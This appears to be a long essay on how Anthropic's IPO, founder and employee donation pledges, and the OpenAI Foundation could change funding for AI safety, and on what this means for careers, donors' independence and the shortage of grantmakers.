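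The first row is 80 per cent of the founders' holdings, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists from the amended prospectus. The staff and matching rows are less certain, because they are TechCrunch's dollar estimates converted back into shares at the $95 price it used. The four sums come to about 18 per cent of the company, which fits Anthropic's statement that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good.

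Each dollar on the share price adds or removes about $3 billion, 27 times what AI safety received in 2024.

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. An Associated Press report carried by KSL values that share at $112 billion at the offer price, and the prospectus figures support this. But the pledges are not legally binding. As Canelakes points out, the prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom.

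Many founders delay giving away shares in order to keep control of their company, but Anthropic's founders can give away their ordinary shares and still hold a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of the prospectus, describes a single special share that the founders own jointly. It carries 50.1 per cent of those votes and no right to profits. A separate trust chooses most of the board.

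About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. TechCrunch put their pledges at about $23 billion. Split evenly among half of the company's 5,300 employees, that would be nearly $9 million each, but the typical pledge is probably far smaller, because early employees own much more than recent ones and former employees may have pledged too.

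**Matching shares.** Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee pledges 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the offer price, the match brings the gift to 40,000 shares, or $3.32 million. The same pledge from a newer employee produces a gift of $1.66 million. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average of 2.3 matching shares for each pledged share, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the better rate. Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost, because the new shares dilute theirs.

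Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *Investing in the public benefit*, that 5 per cent of its shares would go into the Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, in which case the first addition could come at $124.50 a share and would be worth more than $40 billion.

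Anthropic wholly owns the Fund, so the shares have moved to a subsidiary rather than a charity. According to the announcement, this structure makes it easier to switch between different forms of giving. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving but has not published a timetable for spending them.

The announcement also suggests that little of the Fund's money will go to AI safety. Its main example is help for workers who lose out to AI, and it describes safety research as work Anthropic does in-house because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. Anthropic's clearest recent payment for outside work on AI risk came from elsewhere in its budget. In 2026 it gave $40 million, over a third of McAleese's total for 2024, to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

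### When donors can sell

People who owned shares before the listing agreed not to sell them all at once. For most of them, the restriction lasts up to 180 days, until 17 May 2027, but it could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The Associated Press reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring.

Some shares can be sold earlier. A German stock-market article, *Anthropic Aktie*, lists the maximum releases: 303 million shares on 15 December, another 303 million on 5 January, and 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February. Together these are about 1.3 billion shares, or 7 per cent of the company. The dates do not contradict the Associated Press, because early investors as well as staff can sell in these releases. A few employees may be able to donate around the new year, but an organisation should not rely on their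 donations to pay January salaries.

The founders have to wait longest to sell their shares. Their restriction can last up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, but it may end earlier, after the results for the third quarter of 2027. They can sell a portion after about 180 days.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit that had founded it became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the new for-profit company, which was then valued at $500 billion. That stake was worth about $130 billion. Unlike the wealth that Anthropic's founders have pledged, it already belongs to a non-profit.

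The Foundation has committed $25 billion, about a fifth of the stake's original value, to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which is 4 per cent of the commitment and less than 1 per cent of the stake.

AI resilience is the part relevant to AI safety, but OpenAI compared it to the cybersecurity industry, and strengthening society against the misuse of AI is a broader aim than keeping AI systems under human control. OpenAI also didn't say how it would split the $25 billion commitment between health and resilience. If, for illustration, a tenth of the 2026 budget went to AI safety, the field would get $100 million, nearly as much as all the funding McAleese counted for 2024. The true fraction could be much smaller.

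### Ransohoff's estimate

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth as a whole might produce $37 billion to $100 billion a year in charitable giving. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so even the lower figure would add 6 per cent.

The Associated Press calls the calculation "napkin math". It starts from the valuations of the leading American AI companies and counts the money their owners intend to give away. Any yearly figure of this kind assumes that the valuations hold, that the owners follow through, and that they spend the money at a steady rate instead of letting it grow.

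The commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI alone could produce the lower figure. Anthropic's four sums at the offer price and the OpenAI Foundation's stake at its 2025 value total about $380 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to $38 billion, and giving away 5 per cent, the minimum that American law generally requires of private foundations, would come to $19 billion. Reaching $100 billion would mean giving away more than a quarter of the pool every year, so the upper figure needs higher valuations or many more donors.

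Ransohoff's post also said that traditional charities could not use so much money and that people from the technology industry would have to build new ones. Some critics replied that $50 billion a year would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000, each enough to transform a small charity. This is a good reply for food banks but a much weaker one for AI safety, because the field has few organisations and may not have the staff to spend a sudden increase well.

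### Reasons to expect less

The very rich have usually given their money away slowly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many billionaires started giving only long after their companies went public, often after retiring. Even the donors in Todd's 2021 count, who were committed to effective altruism, were giving away about 1 per cent a year of what they had promised. At that rate, the $380 billion would produce $3.8 billion a year for all causes, a tenth of Ransohoff's lower figure.

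Anthropic's donors may move faster. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg changed expectations by setting up their charitable organisations mid-career, around the time of Facebook's listing. Soskis himself thinks the dangers and promise of AI should make these donors feel more urgency. A donor who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has little reason to set up a foundation designed to last for fifty years.

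But Moskovitz's record shows that a willing donor can be slow to give. He and Tuna started Good Ventures in 2011, and in 2025 Berger was still saying that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on AI safety.

Staff pledges could also be delayed because many employees are likely to give through donor-advised funds, which the law does not require to pay out anything in a given year. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, including Daffy. An employee can collect the tax deduction and the match, then leave the money in the account for as long as she likes. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects young AI workers to give quickly, though he has a commercial interest in the accounts. The employee cannot take the money back, however, so she gains nothing for herself by waiting.

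The value of the shares is the least predictable part. Between the low on 25 November and the price on 1 December, the four Anthropic sums gained about $115 billion. OpenAI's valuation is also uncertain. CNA mentions a report that the company was struggling to raise $20 billion.

This resembles the movement's reliance on FTX, but Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would reclaim donations that employees had made from honestly earned shares. A crash might also come with slower progress in AI, which would give the field more time, so the money would tend to be greatest when the problem was most urgent. But a crash would still destroy future grants, which would hurt organisations that had hired people on the strength of a pledge.

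### A range for AI safety alone

If AI safety received 5 per cent of Ransohoff's lower figure, it would get $1.85 billion a year. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation has other inputs that could change the answer just as much:

money for AI safety = intended giving × change in valuations × fraction paid out × share for AI safety

| Case | Intended giving per year | Valuations | Paid out | Share for AI safety | Result per year |
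|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $37 billion | unchanged | 100% | 5% | $1.85 billion |
| Small share | $37 billion | unchanged | 100% | 1% | $370 million |
| Large share | $37 billion | unchanged | 100% | 10% | $3.7 billion |
| Slow payout | $37 billion | unchanged | 25% | 5% | $460 million |
| Valuations halve | $37 billion | halved | 100% | 5% | $925 million |
| All three go badly | $37 billion | halved | 25% | 1% | $46 million |
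| Upper estimate, large share | $100 billion | unchanged | 100% | 10% | $10 billion |

The highest result is more than 200 times the lowest, and none of the inputs in the low case is far-fetched. Anthropic's shares lost a third of their value between the first trade and the low six days later. Even if donors paid out 25 per cent of what they intend, they would be giving faster than the rate Todd found in 2021.

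The share of the money that will go to AI safety is the hardest input to estimate. The OpenAI Foundation and the Public Benefit Fund have both put other causes first. Many effective altruists favour global health or animal welfare, and charities in both areas are already courting Anthropic's staff. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for the kind of work GiveWell funds. On the other hand, Anthropic's employees chose to work at a company that often talks about the dangers of AI. Nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI companies combined.

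A narrower calculation avoids some of these problems by counting only the staff pledges and the match, worth about $66 billion at the offer price. If donors directed a tenth of this to AI safety and spent it over ten years, the field would get about $660 million a year, six times McAleese's total for 2024, even with nothing from the founders, the Fund or OpenAI. The share and the period are both guesses, but this estimate is a better basis for planning than $1.85 billion because it doesn't depend on revocable pledges or on institutions with other priorities.

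The effect on career choice depends on how much new money there is. Suppose it were added to the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, and the number of people stayed the same. In the Cobb–Douglas model, the hypothetical programmer's donation-equivalent of $70,000 would rise to about $73,000 in the worst case in the table, to $116,000 with an extra $660 million, and to $200,000 with an extra $1.85 billion. She could donate an extra $78,000 by earning to give, so that would still be slightly better in the worst case, but direct work would be better in the other two.

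She also has to consider when the money will arrive. If it comes in 2027 or later, a donation made before then may be worth more than the same donation afterwards, as Kaufman argued in December 2025.

### Would the money bias the field?

Part of the AI safety field's work is to scrutinise AI companies. If much of the field's money came from people whose wealth depends on one of those companies, they might fund only the scrutiny they were comfortable with. An EA Forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities whose aims suit their own interests.

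Groups that want to stop or greatly slow the development of advanced AI have the most to lose. Transformer called it reasonable to suspect that little of the money would reach MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is weak evidence, since a funder might reject a protest group for many other reasons. But the ties she has in mind are real. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

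Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. That removes a private motive, but if the non-profit still holds the shares, a fall in Anthropic's value would leave less to give away. Transformer also has an interest in the question, since it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

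Donations from AI company employees pose a harder problem when the recipients review those companies. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models. The new version recommends that large AI companies have outside bodies check their safety claims and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged on LessWrong that Anthropic's employees have many friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the organisations most likely to do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no shares in Anthropic could meet the requirement and still depend on the company's staff for its budget.

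In the same post, Karnofsky argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Critics see this as a convenient conclusion for an Anthropic employee. It may also be correct, because companies are more likely to adopt precautions that don't slow them down. His position is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

There is also a good case that the new money would make the field less dependent on a single funder. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the funding McAleese counted in 2024, and the groups that Good Ventures stopped supporting that year had few other funders to turn to. Thousands of Anthropic employees deciding separately where to give would be less likely to share one funder's blind spots. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to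 depend too heavily on any single funder, and he expected medium-sized donors to play a large part.

This argument is weaker if the donors think alike or take the same advice. Employees of one company share colleagues and many assumptions about AI, and Transformer expects several of them to give through Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy or similar advisers. The number of people choosing grants could then stay small even as the number of donors grew.

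Anthropic's support for Public First Action shows that people in the industry will sometimes pay for campaigns to regulate it. But Anthropic chose a group whose aims it shares, and a company that already takes many precautions may gain when the law forces its rivals to do the same. A gift to an organisation that wants Anthropic to stop training new models would be stronger evidence of independence.

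Exhibits to the prospectus show that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The charities may benefit financially from their shares, but they cannot vote them against him.

Some bias in what gets funded seems likely, even if every donor is sincere, because people who think Anthropic is making a serious mistake are less likely to work there. The bias would matter least for technical research, where outsiders can check the results, and most for groups that assess AI companies or oppose building advanced AI at all. Groups that assess companies could limit how much they accept from those companies' staff, and donors outside the industry could focus on critics that AI company employees are unlikely to support. Both would need to know who already funds these groups, but gifts from donor-advised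 funds can be anonymous.

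## Taking a job at an AI company for its pay and shares

A job at an AI company can be direct work, earning to give, or both. A researcher at Anthropic who studies how to keep its models under control is doing direct work. If she also gives away half her shares, she may donate more than a trader who chose finance for the money. A salesperson at the same company who donates as much is only earning to give, unless the company's success makes AI safer, which people dispute.

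Some people who joined AI companies for the work can now give far more than people who chose a well-paid job in order to donate. Anthropic's 2025 buy-back covered at most 20 per cent of anyone's shares, up to $2 million, so an employee who sold the full $2 million owned at least $10 million in shares. Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise gave about $2 million over 13 years, and the trading firm employee in 80,000 Hours' small sample gave £197,000 over three years. But this comparison, made in hindsight, favours the AI route because it leaves out people who joined start-ups that failed and so have no fortune to give.

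### What a matched pledge is worth

If an early Anthropic employee pledges $1 million of shares, the company's three-to-one match adds $3 million, so charities receive $4 million. The Google engineer in 80,000 Hours' example gives $125,000 a year and would need 32 years to give as much. If money earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, the engineer's donations would never be worth as much as the employee's and the match combined, because $125,000 a year for ever is worth only $2.5 million today.

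These figures depend on when the employee joined. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), an Anthropic employee who had pledged half his shares said that the company matched early employees three to one on up to half of their shares, and later employees one to one on up to a quarter. The table applies both sets of terms to someone with $2 million of shares.

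| Terms | Largest matched pledge | Company's match | Charities receive | Years of $125,000 donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million | 32 |
| Later | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | 8 |

The share price matters even more. *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, a plan for letting staff donate before they could sell, values Anthropic at $60 billion in its worked example. The listing valued the company at 25 times that. Shares worth $1 million at the listing were therefore worth about $40,000 at the earlier valuation, or somewhat more, because Anthropic has since issued new shares.

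A new employee who receives $40,000 of shares at today's price has only $40,000 to pledge. If she gives it all away under the later terms, Anthropic matches a quarter of it, or $10,000. Charities get $50,000, less than five months of the Google engineer's donations. To repeat the early employee's gain, she would need Anthropic's value to rise another 25-fold, to more than $37 trillion.

A new employee who accepts shares as part of her pay is in effect buying them at the market price on the day the company sets the size of her grant. If that price is $112 and the shares fall back to their November low of $73.85, she loses a third of that part of her pay. Now that Anthropic is listed, a programmer who works elsewhere and expects the shares to rise can buy some. Expected growth is therefore no longer much of a reason to take the job, although the salary and any match still are.

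A new recruit should also check whether the company will match their donations. According to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, Anthropic has reserved shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026.

### Adding the effect of the work

For a job at an AI company, the comparison rule needs a term for the work itself:

value of the job = donations + effect of the work

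The effect is in dollars of donations that would do as much good, and it is negative if the work does harm.

The hypothetical programmer could also consider a third employer, Anthropic. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put its offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Suppose $200,000 of this is in shares (an invented figure) and she gives away 30 per cent of the total, or $165,000. If $50,000 of her gift is in shares, the later terms add another $50,000, and charities receive $215,000.

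| Job | Donations | Effect of the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Safety organisation | $12,000 | $70,000 | $82,000 |
| AI company, safety role | $215,000 | $70,000 | $285,000 |
| AI company, other role | $215,000 | unknown | $215,000 plus or minus the effect |

The safety role at the AI company is by far the best option if the work is as useful there as at the safety organisation. The other role at the AI company is better than the software company job as long as it does less than $125,000 of harm a year. She cannot measure that harm, and informed people disagree about whether there is any.

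### The case for joining

The main guidance for people in her position is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the charity substantially revised in August 2024. The article's recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours considers some of these jobs among the best ways to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe and others potentially very harmful.

It favours four kinds of work: technical safety research, some research and advocacy on AI governance, writing and applying the company's safety policies, and information security, such as preventing the theft of a model. People inside a company may have better models, more computing power and more information than outsiders. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that experienced colleagues and mentors help a researcher develop faster.

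Employees may also influence what the company does. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 policy on managing the risks of its models prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. The 2023 version of the charity's guide, *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, listed the chance to shape a company's approach as an advantage, but the revised guide says that this probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. The revised guide also says that "some roles" have high potential, where the earlier version said "many roles". 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained on the EA Forum that events over the previous year had made the charity more concerned about working for these companies.

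Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help decide how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to do useful things that only leading developers can do. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he also puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people.

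His argument is strongest for his own job, which he could not do elsewhere and had spent years preparing for. It is much weaker for a programmer who would build billing software.

### The case against

80,000 Hours thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up the development of dangerous AI. Engineers do this directly, while salespeople and fundraisers bring in the money for it. Faster development leaves less time to make the technology safe. 80,000 Hours allows for exceptions, since a careful company that moves quickly might keep less careful ones from taking the lead, but its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up development.

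Safety research can have this effect too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make AI behave as intended. It also made AI products more useful, which attracted more investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that much safety research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree sharply about which research does.

Some critics oppose taking any job at AI companies, including in safety research. They argue that a company will use whatever safety work improves its products and neglect the harder problems. They also doubt that a newcomer can steer the company or would see the most alarming information. An insider can usually warn the public only once, and by the time she has unmistakable evidence, it may be too late to help.

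These critics make a strong case against joining for influence. Their case against safety research is weaker when the company publishes the results, because outsiders can use them whatever the company's motives are.

Another danger is that employees' views change for bad reasons. A new employee who thinks the company is too relaxed about risk may gradually come to agree with her colleagues, and she will find it hard to tell whether good arguments persuaded her. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company, save money and stay ready to quit. It uses the phrase "golden handcuffs" for pay that keeps people in jobs they think they should leave.

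Carlsmith also accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care most about AI safety. If they all work for one company, they may think alike, and fewer people will be free to criticise it.

### Should the same rule apply to every role?

80,000 Hours' rule against harmful careers applies to the work itself, so the programmer should leave out her donations when she judges whether a job is harmful. In the earlier table, the other role comes out ahead of the software company even after subtracting $100,000 of harm a year, but the rule forbids offsetting that harm with donations.

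Safety and non-safety roles may not be equally harmful, but someone considering either should ask whether the job would be worth doing if they donated nothing. Safety research can easily be worth doing without the donations, even if it speeds up AI a little, but scaling up models usually is not, unless they think the world is better off when this company succeeds.

Job titles are only a rough guide to how a job affects AI risk. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies in August 2026, including about 90 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft is useful however responsible the company is. The research and engineering jobs could include both work that makes models safer and work that makes them more capable.

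80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about its success. The exception is consistent, because if a company makes the world safer, selling its products helps too. But someone who stands to receive a million dollars in shares is badly placed to judge whether she qualifies for it. She should at least discuss it with someone who has nothing to gain from the answer.

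A common reply is that one more employee makes no difference. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would have added only 1/6,000. But a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 6,000 researchers together add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. Each researcher's share is:

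0.01 × 8 billion / 6,000 ≈ 13,000 expected deaths

At $5,000 per life saved, a $4 million donation would save 800 people. By the same arithmetic, a good safety researcher's contribution is also enormous, so the effect of the work matters more than the donations in either kind of role.

The other version of this reply is MacAskill's old defence of controversial careers, that someone else would do the job anyway. 80,000 Hours now considers this argument weak, because the person a company chooses will probably do the harmful work better than the next candidate would.

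### Shares and independence

An employee's shares give her a reason to oppose precautions that would cost the company money. Pledging the shares to charity does not remove this reason if she cares about the charities. Suppose she has $2 million of shares and has pledged half of them under the three-to-one match. If Anthropic stopped building advanced AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, she would lose $1 million and her chosen charities would lose $4 million. A colleague with the same holding and no interest in charity would lose only $2 million.

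Anthropic's leaders appear to worry about this. Fore reports that interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted he would not be happy. The question may put off a few people who care only about money, but most applicants can guess which answer the company prefers.

Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for now, partly so he could donate and partly for his own security and his family. A commenter objected that someone who helps evaluate Claude should not stand to lose huge sums if the model turns out to be unsafe. Another Anthropic employee replied that he hardly ever thought about his shares when arguing for costly precautions, and that his colleagues and social circle probably biased him more.

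People are poor judges of their own biases, so his reply is weak evidence about the shares' influence. His point about colleagues is plausible, but it adds a second problem without solving the first. Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying safety staff the same amount in cash. That would remove the direct link between their judgements and their wealth, although they could still fear losing a high salary. Now that Anthropic is listed, employees who assess its models can also sell their shares once the restrictions end.

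**OpenAI's exit agreements.** Owning shares can also discourage people from criticising a company after they leave. 80,000 Hours reports that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their equity, including vested equity, which they had already earned. The agreements also barred people from revealing that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped the practice after a public outcry.

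An employee who planned to give away $1 million of vested shares might have found it especially hard to refuse to sign, because speaking freely could have cost her charities the money. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. Carlsmith mentions that people in the AI safety community have also criticised Anthropic over secret non-disparagement agreements.

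Owning shares in an AI company can limit which jobs an employee can get next, even if she is free to speak about the company. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a stake in a company they oversee. An employee who keeps her shares for years to donate more may therefore rule herself out of some useful direct work.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Axios' *Scoop* reports that his first shares would have vested in two more months. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* says he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Pretraining is close to the work that 80,000 Hours most wants people to avoid. Coxon had chosen Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, but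 he wrote of it and OpenAI: "Neither company is acting responsibly."

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which counters the view that warnings about AI are a way of advertising its power. He could not say the same about OpenAI, his former employer, because he still owned shares in it. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, so his warning is an informed prediction about the effects of competition rather than a report of misconduct.

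If he had stayed two more months, he could have given the shares to AI safety groups. But he believed the work might help kill everyone, and the rule against harmful careers forbids continuing such work to earn money to donate. His choice also brought the subject far more attention than most donors could buy. His post had over 115 million views when Axios interviewed him.

Some people speak up while staying at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. But Hubinger has a senior post and an established reputation, and a new employee waiting for her first shares to vest may not feel as free to agree in public.

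## Grantmakers, founders and senior staff as the scarce resource

In its August 2026 profile of grantmaking, 80,000 Hours argued that much of the new money for AI safety might take years to reach useful projects, because too few people could do the grantmaker's job of finding and judging those projects for funders. If the argument is right, someone who can make grants, start an organisation or manage researchers may do far more good that way than by donating.

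### What the funding figures cover

According to 80,000 Hours, funding grew from about $9 million from all donors in 2017 to over $400 million from Coefficient Giving alone in 2025, and Coefficient Giving planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

The $9 million figure for 2017 leaves out some large grants. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI that year. With both included, funding grew about ninefold by 2025 instead of 44-fold, though there is a case for leaving out the OpenAI grant because OpenAI also builds advanced AI. 80,000 Hours gives no source for the $9 million, but it would fit the trend in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar 2017), which puts funding at about $6.6 million in 2016. Farquhar's figure includes spending by companies such as DeepMind, so the $9 million may include more than donations.

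Coefficient Giving gave 80,000 Hours the $400 million figure for 2025 privately. Its published total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field and providing services they need) is $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. AI policy may account for the difference between the two 2025 figures, but neither organisation explains it. Technical safety alone grew from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

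The $168 million for 2024 is more than the $111 million McAleese counted for all funders together, so his total for the field is too low.

The $1 billion for 2026 consists of commitments, some of which cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. The field will therefore spend less than $1 billion of it in 2026.

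### From a lead to a grant

A grantmaker first has to find projects that might be worth funding. Some projects apply, and some existing grantees ask for more money. In other cases, the grantmaker identifies a gap in the field, looks for someone to found an organisation that could fill it, and helps them start.

The grantmaker then investigates whether the project would matter if it went well and whether these people could carry it out. Applicants may exaggerate, so she also talks to their former colleagues and neutral experts. Formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less common in AI safety than in global health, and she relies more on past grants, her colleagues' views and her own judgement. She may suggest a different budget or make part of the money depend on results. She then writes a recommendation for whoever approves the grant. After payment, she stays in touch with the grantee, anywhere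 from once a year to every other week.

A shortage of staff can delay any of these stages. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes his two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI policy team. He regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. He spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees and hiring.

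Delays in grantmaking can end a project. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company and started an organisation with Coefficient Giving's money. Both had other job offers, and she thought a slower or less well-staffed funder would probably have lost them.

A simple equation shows how staff numbers limit spending:

money granted = number of grantmakers × money each one handles

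Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, writes that her team at Coefficient Giving has 11 staff and makes up a third of the organization's capacity for AI grants, which implies about 33 people in total. If they had all worked there throughout 2025, they would have handled about $12 million each. To commit $1 billion in 2026, Coefficient Giving would need either about 83 people working at that rate or 33 people handling $30 million each.

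Coefficient Giving seems mostly to have raised the amount of money each grantmaker handles. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for AI safety and other catastrophic risks date from 2026.

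In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on track to nearly triple. This growth counts against treating the number of grantmakers as a hard limit. However, large renewals are the easiest grants to speed up. A small, unfamiliar group can take as long to assess as a large one, for a much smaller grant.

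### How much a new grantmaker adds

In the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The $30 million figure is close to the average of $1 billion divided among 33 people. One more grantmaker may add less than the average, because existing staff presumably handle the best and easiest grants already.

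Nor is the $30 million new money. Muehlhauser wrote that without the extra grantmaker it would usually sit in an account for another year. The new grantmaker therefore gets some of it to projects a year sooner:

value added = money moved × share that would otherwise wait × loss from waiting a year

The table applies this to $30 million, using invented figures for the other two inputs.

| Case | Share that would otherwise wait | Loss from waiting a year | Value added |
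|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% | 5% | $375,000 |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | $1.5 million |
| Urgent | 80% | 30% | $7.2 million |

The share depends on what other people would have funded. 80,000 Hours argues that many good projects are hard to spot and would otherwise go unfunded. It also warns that other funders may have rejected a project for good reasons, in which case moving the money sooner achieves little.

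The loss from waiting to give depends mainly on how soon transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, money given later may come too late to help. Organisations also need time to hire and grow. But invested money earns a return, and a funder may know more in a year.

A good grantmaker can add value in other ways. Hazell suggested to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that it start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Improving $30 million of grants by 3 per cent would be worth another $900,000.

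Suppose a grantmaker's salary and managers' time cost $250,000 a year. After subtracting that, the cautious case still leaves $125,000, more than the extra $78,000 the hypothetical programmer could donate. There may also be no need to subtract the value of a runner-up's work, because Muehlhauser says the post often stays empty when a strong candidate turns down an offer.

The programmer would still have to get the job. Coefficient Giving received over 1,500 applications in this recruitment round, according to a rejection email that a commenter quoted under Muehlhauser's post. If it hired 15 people (an invented number), an average applicant had a 1 per cent chance. In the middle case, her application would be worth 1 per cent of $1.25 million, or $12,500. That is a good return on a few days' work, but it doesn't justify resigning from a job that lets her donate.

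### Is staff time really the limit?

Scott Alexander, a writer who has assessed grants part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled that Coefficient Giving could be so short of grantmakers. He could name five organisations able to use another $10 million, and the Fund's temporary assessors directed millions of dollars after a month or two of work.

Muehlhauser replied that good organisations might still lack money for several reasons. Some wanted to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Others were waiting for a decision, or had received a grant too recently for staff to look at them again. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. More grantmakers would shorten the wait but would not help organisations below the standard.

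Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, assumed 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If organisations have ten people each, that is about three organisations per grantmaker, which he thought was very few. Hazell's own estimate, on which he spent only 20 minutes, was 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that it was more useful to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if they had funding.

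That reply is reasonable, but it means the case for more grantmakers depends on their ability to create new projects. Muehlhauser expected his team to spend most of its added staff time on planning and finding founders, which takes far more time per dollar than renewing grants. His $30 million figure may therefore overstate how much money these recruits would move, although an organisation they helped to start could be worth more than a renewed grant.

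Aaron Scher, who also commented on the post, thought the field had plenty of money and not enough strong applicants. He argued that more grantmakers would then be valuable only if they could find founders and help them succeed, and he had seen no evidence that justified confidence in this. Hazell says many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often grantmakers' searches for founders succeed.

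### Which people are scarce

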